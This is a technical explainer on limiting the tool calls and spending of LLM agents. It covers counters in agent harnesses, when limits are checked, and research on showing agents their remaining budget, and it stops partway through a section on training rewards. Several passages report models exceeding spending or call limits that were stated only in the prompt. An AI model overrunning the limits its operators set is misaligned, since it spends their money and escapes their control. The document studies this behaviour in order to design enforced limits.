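Docker's *Budget*, from the software company's documentation for its agent program, describes a solution. Docker's budgets limit money, tokens and working time, but the same design works for calls. Agents that use the same named budget spend from one shared amount, and every sub-agent also spends from the budget for the whole run. In Docker's example, a main agent and a researcher share a budget called `shell-work`, and together they can spend three cents. A developer who wants separate allowances gives them separate names. For calls, a shared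 budget means

$$\sum_{a} c_i^{(a)} \le b_i$$

where $c_i^{(a)}$ is the number of calls agent $a$ makes to tool $i$.

Tools can share a limit too. In *Enhancement*, a proposal on LangChain's forum, Jameskanyiri asked whether a limiter for several tools should keep a separate count for each or one count for the group. A reply favoured separate limits, with a shared count as an option. If the shop's agent has `search_web` and `search_news`, separate limits of five allow ten searches that do nearly the same thing, so a shared limit makes more sense. `find_orders` and `cancel_order` need separate limits, because otherwise lookups could use up the shared limit before the agent makes its one cancellation, or an agent that makes no lookups could use the whole limit on cancellations.

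### Where to keep the count

The model must not be able to change the count, so the harness should store it outside the conversation. LangChain keeps it in the agent's state, the data the harness carries from step to step. LangChain's *ToolCallLimitState* describes a dictionary with one entry per tool and an `__all__` entry for limits on all tools together.

A simpler method is to count the past calls in the conversation whenever the model requests another. The count will be too low if the harness has replaced older messages that contained calls with a summary, as often happens with long-running agents. Anthropic's token budgets have a similar problem when the developer's own code does the summarising. The server has no record of how many tokens the deleted messages used, so the developer has to send the remaining budget with each later request.

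Restarting a server can also reset a count. Docker, for example, keeps its counters in memory, so they return to zero even if the agent resumes a stored conversation. This may not matter much for a limit on searches, but the count for a limit on payments should be stored in a database so that it survives a crash.

A limit covers only the calls that pass through the program counting them. Docker's budgets do not apply to work that its program hands to an outside harness. Similarly, a counter in the developer's harness misses searches that run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, so those searches need the provider's own limit. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, where Anthropic runs the whole loop, web search is on by default and has no `max_uses` setting.

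### When to check

A harness can enforce an exact limit only if it checks after the model has written its calls and before any of them run. LangChain's limiter does this. Strands and Docker check their limits between turns, so everything in the current turn finishes first. If a harness checked a call limit of $b$ this way, and the model could write up to $m$ calls in one output, the total could reach

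$$b - 1 + m$$

With a limit of 3 and outputs of up to ten calls, that is 12.

When the harness checks limits between turns, every call in the conversation already has a result, so the developer can continue the same conversation later. Strands Agents gives this as a reason for its design. Token and money limits mostly have to be checked this way, because the harness can't tell how many tokens an output will use, or what it will cost, until the model has written it. The harness can check a call limit sooner, because it can count the direct calls in an output before running them and check nested calls as they arrive.

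### What happens when the limit is reached

Suppose an agent may call `search` three times and has used two. The model then requests three more searches in parallel, one each for the prices of suppliers A, B and C. LangChain offers three behaviours for this situation: `continue`, `end` and `error`. The last row of the table shows a harness that checks the limit only between turns.

| Behaviour | Searches that run now | What happens next | Total |
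|---|---|---|---|
| `continue` | A | The model reads A's result and two errors, then carries on | 3 |
| `end` | None | The run stops with a message to the user | 2 |
| `error` | None | The program that started the agent receives an exception | 2 |
| Check between turns | A, B and C | The harness finds that the total is too high | 5 |

LangChain's limiter uses `continue` by default. In Supermodel Tools' *_separate_tool_calls()*, another copy of LangChain's code, the limiter goes through the calls in the order the model wrote them, allows each one that fits within the limit and blocks the rest. Supermodel Tools' *test_parallel_tool_calls_with_limit_continue_mode()* contains LangChain's own test of a similar case, with three searches, a limit of 1 and no earlier calls. The first search runs, the other two return errors, and the model gets another turn. Agno also runs as many calls as the limit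 allows, and Claude's web search returns the error `max_uses_exceeded` for each direct search over the limit.

Dividing a batch this way is harmless for searches but risky for changes that belong together. Suppose the model requests `cancel_order` and `issue_refund` for the same order, and only the refund tool has reached its limit. The harness cancels the order and blocks the refund, so the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The harness should either check the limits for every call in such a group before running any of them or offer a single tool that makes all the changes.

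Under `end`, search A does not run even though it fits within the limit. LangChain's test for this case, *test_parallel_tool_calls_with_limit_end_mode()* in Supermodel Tools, passes only if no search succeeds and there are exactly two error messages, one for each blocked call. In that version, the allowed call stayed in the conversation without a result, which can make LangChain reject the conversation when the user tries to continue it. The current version also adds a message for each skipped call, including calls to other tools.

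The February code also appears to add search A to the conversation count even though `end` prevents it from running. The counter then shows three searches when the agent has made two, and the next run in the same conversation has one fewer search available. In a May 2026 release of the JavaScript version, LangChain supports `end` only for a single call and raises an error if the output contains several. A developer who moves an agent from Python to JavaScript with the same settings could therefore see it crash where it used to stop without an error.

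With `error`, the exception shows five calls against a limit of three, because it counts every call the model requested. A developer who reads the log might think that five searches ran. The program that catches the exception also has to repair the conversation before continuing, since the model's last message may contain three calls without results.

For read-only tools, `continue` is usually the best choice, because the model can still answer with what it has found. `continue` also needs a turn limit, because the model can keep requesting the blocked search, and each attempt uses another output. `end` suits an agent that talks to a user who can decide what to do next. `error` suits tests and automated jobs in which exceeding the limit indicates a bug.

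Systems differ in what happens when an agent reaches a limit. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues limited each tool to 100 calls and ended the run as soon as any tool reached its limit. This rule is simple enough for an experiment, but it would be harsh in a product, because an agent could use its last search to find the right page and then be unable to open it, even if it had hardly used its limit for reading pages. Anthropic's session budgets, described in Avilla's developer tutorial *Budgets* (2026), pause the agent when it reaches a spending cap. The agent's files and conversation are kept, and it resumes automatically if the developer raises the cap. With Docker, reaching a budget ends the run permanently, and the developer has to edit the configuration to allow more.

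The log should always record why a run stopped, because otherwise a run cut short by the limit looks the same as one that finished. Docker's message includes the setting to change and the amount used, as in "used $0.0312 of $0.0300".

### A counter in pseudocode

The following function checks, counts and runs a single call.

```
limits = {"search": 3, "find_orders": 5, "cancel_order": 1}

handle(call, run_id):
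    lock the counts for run_id
        if call.id is already recorded:
            unlock and return its saved result, or "still running"
        used  = stored count for (run_id, call.tool)
        limit = limits[call.tool], or 0 if the tool is not listed
        if used >= limit:
            unlock and return an error:
                "limit_reached: {used} of {limit} calls used, not run"
        store used + 1 and record call.id
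    unlock
    result = run the tool, or an error message if it fails
    save the result under call.id
    return result
```

In the example with three suppliers, the stored count starts at two, which is below the limit of three. Search A raises the count to three and runs. Searches B and C return errors because the count has already reached the limit. The harness passes the calls to this function in the order the model wrote them, but it doesn't have to wait for A's result before handling B.

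The lock is needed because the harness may handle several calls at once. Without it, calls A, B and C could all read a count of two before any of them stores three, and all would run. The lock covers only the counting, so calls that the limit allows can still run in parallel.

The function also stores the new count before the tool starts. If the program crashes during a payment, the payment has already been counted, so restarting the agent doesn't allow an extra one. The disadvantage is that a call can count without having run, but for payments this is clearly better than failing to count one that went through.

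The identifier prevents the harness from running the same call twice, for example after a lost connection. But if the model writes the same request again, the new request has a new identifier and counts as a new call. Anthropic notes that Claude typically repeats a request when a nested call gets no answer within about four minutes. The first call may still be running then, so a slow tool can use up two calls for one piece of work.

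Every tool call has to go through `handle`, including nested calls and calls from sub-agents. A sub-agent has to use the `run_id` of the run that started it, and the harness has to supply that identifier. If the model could write it as an argument, it could get a fresh set of limits by using a new identifier. A tool missing from the list gets a limit of zero, so a developer who adds a tool and forgets its limit will notice immediately.

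The function implements `continue`. For `end` or `error`, the harness has to count the calls to each tool in the whole output before running any of them. If any tool would go over its limit, the harness runs none of the calls, gives each one a result that explains why, and leaves the counts unchanged.

### Advisory and enforced limits

An *enforced limit* applies no matter what the model writes, while an *advisory limit* is only stated to the model. The line "Limit: 5 calls per run" in the specification of `find_orders` is advisory until the harness has a counter that enforces it.

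Anthropic's task budgets are advisory limits on tokens. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000, and the model receives a running countdown so that it can finish within the budget. Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because Claude may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. The enforced limit is a separate setting, `max_tokens`, which cuts off the output of a single request wherever it is. One turn can include many requests, so `max_tokens` doesn't limit the turn's total tokens.

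In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks a code repository for security problems. Over three requests, the model writes 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of new tool results. The countdown falls by 19,000, because each token counts once even though the developer's program resends the conversation with every request. Strands' `total_tokens` limit counts the full input and output of every request, which comes to about 36,000 tokens for the same run. A developer who copies a token limit from one product to the other could therefore allow about half or twice as much work as intended.

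Session budgets are enforced limits on spending. In Avilla's demonstration, an agent writes a market report with a cap of ten cents. It runs a script that makes ten web searches, and the session then pauses after spending 12 cents. The service checks the cap between requests to the model, so a request that exceeds the cap still finishes. After Avilla raises the cap to $5, the agent completes the report for a total of $1.83. The cap includes the cost of any sub-agents.

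The cap applies only to the list price of the model's tokens, not to search fees. Ten searches at the ordinary API price would add ten cents, as much as the entire cap. A harness can enforce a spending limit only on what it can price. Docker counts a model without a known price as free and shows a warning, while Anthropic refuses to start a budgeted session with such a model. Refusing is safer for an agent that runs overnight, because nobody will read the warning.

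Anthropic recommends combining an advisory limit with an enforced one, but its task budgets and session budgets can't be used together, because task budgets don't work in Managed Agents and session budgets work only there. For calls to their own tools, developers can build both kinds of limit from a single counter. The harness uses the counter to enforce the limit and also reports the count to the model after each result. Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker does only the reporting, using a short block that lists the calls used and remaining for each tool. Their experiments measured how this changes an agent's behaviour.

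The report belongs at the end of the conversation, next to the latest result, so that the provider can still reuse its computation for the earlier text. The figures should come directly from the stored count and the enforced limit, so that they stay correct when the developer changes the limit.

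## How agents behave under a limit

A limit stops an agent from making more calls once it has used up its allowance. If the harness also shows the model how many calls remain, the model may choose its calls differently long before it reaches the limit. This use of the remaining count is called *budget awareness*.

Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by changing one thing at a time. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The agent could search the web and open pages, with a separate limit for each tool. Its accuracy was as follows:

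| | Limit of 10 per tool | Limit of 100 per tool |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not see the count | 10.3% | 12.6% |
| The model sees the count | 12.8% | 14.6% |

Raising the limit from 10 to 100 added about two points whether or not the agent saw the count, and showing the count added about two points at either limit. The higher limit helped so little because the agent hardly used the extra calls. At a limit of 100 without the count, it averaged 14.2 searches and 1.4 opened pages per question, and no run reached the limit. The agent stopped because it had found an answer it considered good enough or because it was stuck. The two points gained by showing the count at this limit therefore came from the text the model read.

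### What the Budget Tracker shows the model

The Budget Tracker, which supplied the count, has two parts. One is the block that follows every tool result:

```
<budget>
Query Budget Used: 4, Query Budget Remaining: 6,
URL Budget Used: 0, URL Budget Remaining: 10
</budget>
```

Each query in a request counts separately, so a request with four queries uses four units. The prompt also begins with a guideline for how the model should behave at each level.

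| Share remaining | Searches per request | Pages per request | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | Up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries | 1–2 | Fill specific gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one fact or answer |
| Under 10%, or one tool used up | 1, only if essential | 1, only if essential | Answer, or write "None" |

With a limit of 10, an agent that follows the guideline might send batches of four, two, two, one and one queries. With a limit of 100, it stays at the top level until it has used more than 30 queries. If it makes about 14 searches, it never leaves that level, and the tracker is mostly advice to search broadly and open two or three pages.

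At a limit of 10, the tracker raised the average number of opened pages from 0.60 to 1.09, while searches rose only from 7.9 to 8.5. Reading full pages probably helps with BrowseComp questions, which often depend on details that search snippets leave out. But the guideline recommends opening pages, and Liu and colleagues did not test showing the number of calls left without the guideline. Some of the gain may therefore come from the advice rather than from knowing that number.

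### What the extra accuracy costs

Liu and colleagues report the average cost per question, pricing each search or opened page at a tenth of a cent. Dividing that cost by the accuracy gives the average cost per correct answer.

| Agent | Accuracy | Calls per question | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 10, no count | 10.3% | 8.5 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Limit 30, no count | 10.5% | 15.1 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
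| Limit 100, no count | 12.6% | 15.6 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| Limit 10, with count | 12.8% | 9.6 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the last agent matches the third at 31% lower cost. The saving comes from the limit, though, since the agent with a limit of 10 and no count is cheaper still. Adding the count raises the cost by 1.6 cents per question and accuracy by 2.5 points, or 64 cents for each additional correct answer. Raising the limit to 100 instead costs about $2 for each.

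Tool fees make up less than a fifth of the cost in every row, and tokens make up the rest. At Anthropic's price of one cent per search, the third agent's searches alone would cost 14 cents per question, more than its total cost in the table. A limit on searches would save much more at that price.

### How far to trust the gain

Liu and colleagues set a limit of 100 and ran each configuration three times on three sets of questions: BrowseComp, its 289-question Chinese counterpart, and 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require searching.

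| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 ± 1.2 → 14.6 ± 1.2 | 31.5 ± 1.5 → 32.9 ± 0.5 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 21.8 ± 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 ± 0.5 → 10.7 ± 0.2 | 26.5 ± 0.7 → 28.7 ± 1.7 | 14.7 ± 1.1 → 17.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 ± 0.6 → 14.0 ± 0.5 | 29.1 ± 1.7 → 31.1 ± 1.2 | 20.5 ± 0.5 → 23.0 ± 0.5 |

Several of these gains are about as large as the spread between runs. On HLE-Search, a gain of 1.3 points amounts to fewer than three questions. However, all nine differences are positive. If the tracker had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, that would happen by chance once in $2^9 = 512$ times. The comparisons share questions, so the true probability is higher. A small benefit is still likely, but its size for any one model is uncertain.

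Some of the measured effect of the limit itself is also probably chance. Without the count, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.4% when the limit went from 30 to 50 calls. Only 9.2% of its runs had reached the limit of 30, so about a fifth of those would have to become correct, with at most 20 more searches each, to explain the 1.9-point gain. That is well above the agent's usual success rate, and the questions in those runs are probably harder than average.

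The strongest evidence comes from programming. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs bugs in real software. With a limit of 50 calls per task, it solved 36.8% of the tasks without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using about 46 calls per task in both cases. That difference of 93 tasks is too large to be chance. With a limit of 70 calls, the gap narrowed to 7 percentage points (63.0% without the tracker and 70.0% with it). The tracker probably helps because a coding agent has to finish and submit a repair before its calls run out, and without the count it can't tell when to stop investigating.

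A test with simulated retail customers fits this explanation. With a limit of ten calls in total, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 47.8% on 114 tasks from τ²-bench without the tracker and 55.5% with it. It also used fewer calls with the tracker, 5.4 instead of 6.3. Newer models have replaced all the models in these tests, and a model that plans better by itself may gain less from the tracker.

### Planning and verification in BATS

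Liu and colleagues also built a larger system, Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling (BATS), which uses the count to decide whether to continue a line of search.

1. The model sorts the clues in the question. Broad clues, such as a profession, serve to find candidates. Narrow details serve to check them later.
2. It writes a plan as a branching checklist and marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done, with the calls used. Failed steps stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
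3. When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt checks it against every clue and marks each one as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable.
4. If every clue fits, the system stores the answer and starts a new attempt. If a few clues remain open and enough calls are left, it continues. If the answer contradicts a clue or the calls are running low, it abandons the approach and tries another.
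5. A short summary of the failed attempt replaces the full record, so the next attempt can use what the agent learned.
6. When either tool reaches its limit, a model picks the best of the verified answers. If there are none, the system returns the last candidate.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp to 24.6%, nearly double the simple agent's. Liu and colleagues traced the source of the gain by testing BATS with parts switched off.

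| Configuration | BrowseComp accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple agent | 12.6% |
| With the Budget Tracker | 14.6% |
| With planning and verification, stopping at the first verified answer | 18.7% |
| With new attempts until a tool reaches its limit | 24.6% |

Half of the total gain comes from continuing after the first verified answer. Removing verification from the third configuration lowered accuracy to 15.4%, and removing planning lowered it to 17.0%. On the Chinese questions, removing planning had the larger effect, lowering accuracy from 39.1% to 34.6%, while removing verification lowered it to 37.7%.

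BATS cost about $1.10 per question, or about $4.50 per correct answer, while the simple agent cost 10 cents per question. BATS averaged 87 searches and 14 opened pages per question. So many more calls should bring some gain in accuracy, so the fairer comparison is with a simple agent run several times, with the answer chosen by majority vote. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate than majority voting at every level of spending Liu and colleagues tested. When BATS could stop at its first verified answer, it reached 37% on the Chinese set for about 23 cents per question, while majority voting cost more than 50 cents for a similar result.

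### Diminishing returns from extra calls

Most of the benefit of searching comes from the first few calls. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested the agent Search-R1 on 200 questions. It answered 18.5% correctly with no searches, 34.0% with one, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four. When the agent decided how often to search, 27% of its searches came after it could already have given the right answer. On ten questions, it had a correct answer but changed to a wrong one after searching again.

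Where the curve flattens depends on the task. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) varied the limit for an agent built on DeepSeek V4-Flash. Accuracy rose sharply as the limit increased from 10 to 30 calls, then levelled off. On the larger set of 258 questions, the limit cut short 118 runs at 10 calls and 11 at 30. When few runs were cut short, the average run had about 13 turns with calls, so a limit set at that average would have stopped many useful runs.

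In *InterLV-Search*, Hou, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared searching a fixed collection with searching the open web. Their questions require an agent to alternate between text and images, for example by recognising a city from its skyline and then looking up its twin towns. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and limited the number of turns, which they call interactions. On the fixed collection, accuracy levelled off after about five to seven interactions. The questions there follow a set path of six steps on average, and more searching finds nothing new once the agent has completed it.

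On the open web, the first five interactions brought a large improvement, and further ones often helped the agent try other pages or recover from a bad result. Some models did not improve steadily, because extra results can mislead them. Hou and colleagues allow up to three calls per interaction on the open web, so their limit of ten interactions permits up to 30 calls.

Open-web agents do not always benefit from a higher search limit. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) tested agents on questions about Korea and raised the limit from 10 searches to 20. Accuracy fell by one point for Gemma 4 31B and rose by four for K-EXAONE.

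An agent may already have gone wrong before it makes its later calls. *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined failed runs of eight search agents and found that the agents made an average of 16.7 more calls after the decisive error. Only 22.8% of the failures occurred because the agent never retrieved the necessary evidence. Agents that searched a lot had fewer failures of this kind, but they more often lost track of a good candidate or ignored a condition in the question. Extra calls can't fix those mistakes unless the agent also checks its work, which may be why BATS gained more from a high limit than the simple agent did.

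### Limits that exist only in the prompt

All the limits so far were enforced. Several studies have tested advisory limits, and models often exceed them.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave models $10,000 to spend on web searches for 500 questions. They varied the price of a search. At $50, the money paid for 200 searches. Before each question, the prompt gave the price and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. One version also gave the number of searches left. Most models searched less as the price rose, but still exceeded the limit. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 barely responded to the price. All of the models exceeded the limit when they had to calculate the number of remaining searches themselves, so a harness should always state how many are left.

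The models were also poor at choosing when to search. Wu and colleagues compared answers with and without a forced search. In one task with GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the answers that needed improvement, but made 32% of the good ones worse. Asked about "Sky Blue", the model described the colour accurately from memory. When given search results about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, it wrote about the club and made errors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on this task when it chose whether to search, about the same as with no searches. With perfect choices, it would have searched on 39% of the questions and scored 0.94.

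To improve these choices, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model needs help. With searches allowed on 40% of the questions, the classifier raised the scores of six open models by 0 to 0.05. But with a calculator as the tool, Mistral's score on one set of arithmetic problems fell from 0.51 to 0.43. The method also requires access to the activations, which providers of hosted models don't offer.

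In a second test, described in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) took 765 tasks from StableToolBench, gave each a budget of 50 units and offered about 20 tools at random prices between 5 and 50. Without any price information, GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget in 65.5% of the tasks and GPT-5 nano in 75.3%. When the harness reported the spending after every call, the rates fell to 32.8% and 12.4%. Even the lower rate, about one task in eight, would be unacceptable with real money.

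*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), from Apple, also found that agents frequently exceed a stated allowance if their training never penalised it. This is partly because models misjudge how much they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents repeatedly estimate the resources they would need to finish a task. Agents that were good at the tasks were only slightly better at the estimates, with a correlation of about 0.35. *AllocBench* (2026), summarising that work, notes that even frontier models were too optimistic.

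### Checking the rest of the plan before each call

An enforced limit prevents overspending, but it can stop an agent halfway through a task it could have finished more cheaply. Liu, Tian and colleagues designed a planner called INTENT to avoid such stops. When the agent proposes a call, the harness first simulates the rest of the run to find out which calls the agent plans to make. A smaller trained model writes a plausible result for the proposed call, as though it had returned what the agent needed, and the agent continues from there to a simulated answer.

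Real calls can fail, and agents tend to retry them. INTENT therefore estimates for each planned call $k$ the probability $\rho_k$ that it will give the agent what it wants. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs $1/\rho_k$ attempts on average. With a price of $p_k$ per attempt and $B_t$ units left, the harness allows the proposed call if it is affordable now and

$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{p_k}{\rho_k} \le B_t$$

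where the developer chooses $\gamma$, and a higher value makes the harness more cautious.

Suppose the agent has 50 units left and plans a search that uses 10 and a data lookup that uses 25. The plan uses 35 units if both calls succeed on the first try. If the search succeeds half the time and the lookup 80% of the time, the expected use is $10/0.5 + 25/0.8 = 51.25$ units. With $\gamma = 1$, the harness blocks the search and shows the agent the planned calls with their chances of success, so it can look for a plan that uses fewer units. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate drops to about 46 and the harness allows the search.

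| Method | GPT-4.1 mini solved | GPT-5 nano solved | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 48.5% | 32.8% and 12.4% |
| Abandoning calls that would overspend | 44.9% | 57.2% | None |
| BATS | 53.0% | 52.8% | None |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% | None |

Even the simple enforced method in the second row beat the prompt alone. BATS did worse than that method with GPT-5 nano and took 7.7 times as long as an unrestricted agent. BATS was designed for web search, so this is a hard test of how well it transfers to other tasks. INTENT took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as the unrestricted agent and used 1.7 to 2.4 times as many tokens, so it is worth using only if tool calls are expensive compared with tokens.

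Liu, Tian and colleagues assigned the prices at random, so expensive tools were no better on average than cheap ones. In a real market, the agent would more often have to decide whether better data is worth a higher price. Training INTENT's predictor also requires a few thousand records of earlier calls.

### When the limit becomes a target

Showing the count can also make an agent search for longer than it should. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied agents whose search tool had silently broken and returned irrelevant paragraphs. The agents had eight actions to answer a question. They described 97–100% of the results as useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions by itself. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

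Zhang and colleagues then told the models about the limit, showed a counter, allowed answers from memory and warned that a missing answer counted as wrong. Models that used to run out of actions now answered. Over a mix of working and failing tools, the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 19% to 33%. But with a broken tool, the smaller models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. Doubling the limit to 16 moved those answers to the sixteenth action and roughly doubled the number of calls, without improving success.

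Telling models in the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly, as some ignored the rule or stopped early regardless of the results. The rule worked for every model when the harness enforced it by removing all actions except answering. With enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 5, which already based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, gained only two percentage points on 100 questions.

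Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, found a similar problem in agents that answer questions about code. In one run, Qwen3-8B could have given a better answer after its third call than the one it gave 26 calls later. They tried the Budget Tracker with a limit of 29 calls and concluded that methods without training were either ineffective or costly for this task. They point out that an agent can't judge from the number of calls left whether it already has enough information.

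This may explain why the tracker helped on BrowseComp but not here. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give up on BrowseComp with most of its calls unused, so a reminder of the remaining calls encouraged useful work. If an agent already searches too much, the same reminder gives it no reason to stop. Developers should find out whether their agent gives up too early or searches too much before they show it a count.

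The wording of the notice also matters. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) updates the count after every tenth of the allowance and sends "FINISH NOW" when the allowance is almost gone, which leaves the model a turn to answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how often an agent may ask the user optional questions. It tells the agent in the notice that identity checks and required confirmations don't count toward the limit, so the agent has no reason to skip a safety step to save a question.

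### How to recognise these behaviours in a log

Much of what agents do under a limit follows four patterns. A developer can detect them from the calls, their results and the count.

| Behaviour | What the log contains | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | An answer with most calls unused and few pages opened | Ask the agent to continue and see whether the answer improves |
| Spending everything | A count equal to the limit, with the answer in the last permitted output | Double the limit and see whether the answers move with it |
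| Repeating a query | The same or nearly the same arguments, and results with nothing new | Count the results that contain no new page or record |
| Guessing at the end | A final answer that no result supports | Look for the answer and its evidence in the results |

Easy questions need few calls, so a short run is not necessarily a fault. In *K-BrowseComp*, most models used more searches on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right, but A.X-4.0 used fewer, which suggests that it stopped searching too soon.

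It can also be reasonable for an agent to use every call it is allowed. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that incorrect runs were twice as long as correct ones, and argues that the agents kept searching because they still lacked the answer, which their queries couldn't find. The evidence usually turned up early or not at all, so stopping such runs sooner would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

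Agents sometimes reword the queries they repeat, so checking a log only for exact copies will miss some of the repetition. In the same study, 20–29% of search episodes were redundant, and another 50–70% were unproductive in other ways. Liu, Tian and colleagues observed that retries are also a common way to overspend on tools that charge per call.

Whether a final guess is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a wrong answer counted no worse than a missing one, so guessing from memory was the best choice once the tool had failed. For a shop's support agent, guessing whether an order has shipped is worse than admitting that the lookup failed. The Budget Tracker's guideline lets the model write "None" when it is uncertain and has no calls left. The log should record these answers separately from wrong ones, because an agent that admits it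 has no answer needs a different fix from one that invents an answer.

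## Training a model to work within a limit

A counter in the prompt only gives the model information, while reinforcement learning can change how the model uses it. The reward and the limits used in training determine which habits the model learns.

### Learning from scored runs

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 by giving each run a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer exactly and 0 if it didn't. They did not rate individual searches as good or bad.

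One of the two algorithms they tried, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several runs on the same question. It compares the reward $r_i$ of each run with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes the tokens of a run more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of five runs are correct, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so $A_i$ is about +1.22 for each correct run and −0.82 for each wrong one. If all five runs earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

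The update covers only the tokens that the mask described earlier marks as the model's own. Without the mask, every successful run would also train the model to write the retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training Qwen2.5-7B with the other algorithm, PPO, which trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it.

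The score of 0.431 was also the main result of Search-R1 in 2025. A version of the same model that received one set of search results before answering scored 0.304, so the relative gain was 41%. The gain was 20% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model searched more and more as training went on, and was not penalized for this because the reward did not depend on the number of searches.

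### Habits from a fixed limit

If a run needs more calls than the limit allows, it earns no reward, so training can't reinforce a strategy that takes longer. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) showed this with agents that click and type their way through websites, though the limits were on steps rather than calls to one tool. An agent trained with at most 5 steps learned quickly and then got worse. In tests that allowed many more steps, it often stopped too early.

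A high limit caused a different problem. The training method taught the agent to imitate every action in a successful run, useful or not. An agent trained with a limit of 20 steps therefore began to associate going back and trying random links with success, and it learned slowly.

Raising the limit during training worked better than either. Gemma 3 12B attempted 427 tasks on real websites after four kinds of training:

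| Step limit in training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

Training with a fixed limit of 30 made the agent perform worse than it did without training. The rising limit didn't help everywhere. On GitHub, the agent trained with it solved 45.2% of the tasks, compared with 70.9% when the limit was fixed at 10. In some runs, it also went to Bing instead of using a site's own filters.

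It is less clear how fast the limit should rise. In a smaller test, multiplying the limit gave 32.25% and adding one step per round gave 29.50%. But adding one step per round only raised the limit from 10 to 20 over ten rounds, so the slower schedule also ended at a lower limit. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) also raises its turn limit in phases, after early experiments in which starting with many turns often led to unproductive actions and training collapse.

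### AnySearch: one model for several limits

A product may need two searches for a quick reply and five for a careful one, and training a separate model for each is expensive. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained a single model to respond to whatever search limit is given in the prompt. Their method, AnySearch, takes 500 training steps.

1. In the first 100 steps, the harness shows the count at the start of every turn, for example `<budget> remaining=3; used=2; total=5 </budget>`. The prompt tells the model to write down whether it has enough information and whether another search is worth its cost.
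2. Over the same 100 steps, the limit falls from 5 to 1, with 20 steps at each level. The model learns how to search while calls are plentiful, then when to search as they become scarce.
3. For the other 400 steps, the display and the instructions for written analysis disappear. The prompt states only the total number of searches available.
4. In this second phase, the harness draws the limit at random and favours the limits at which the model does worst.

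For the random draw, let $g(b)$ be the gap between the model's accuracy at its best limit and its recent accuracy at limit $b$. Leaving out a tiny constant, the probability of drawing $b$ is

$$P(b) = 0.4\,\frac{g(b)}{\sum_{b'} g(b')} + 0.6 \times \frac{1}{5}$$

The second term gives every limit at least 12% of the draws. At step 150 of Qwen3-4B's training, the limits from 1 to 5 had shares of 30%, 24%, 19%, 15% and 12%, respectively. Drawing all limits with equal probability lowered accuracy at low limits, and removing the guaranteed share lowered it at high ones.

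AnySearch starts training with a high limit and lowers it, the opposite of the schedule used for the web agents. The schedules probably differ because an agent with 30 steps has much more room to get off track than one with five searches. Sun and colleagues did not test a rising limit.

### The reward for unused calls

The total reward for a run is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{length}} + \gamma\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

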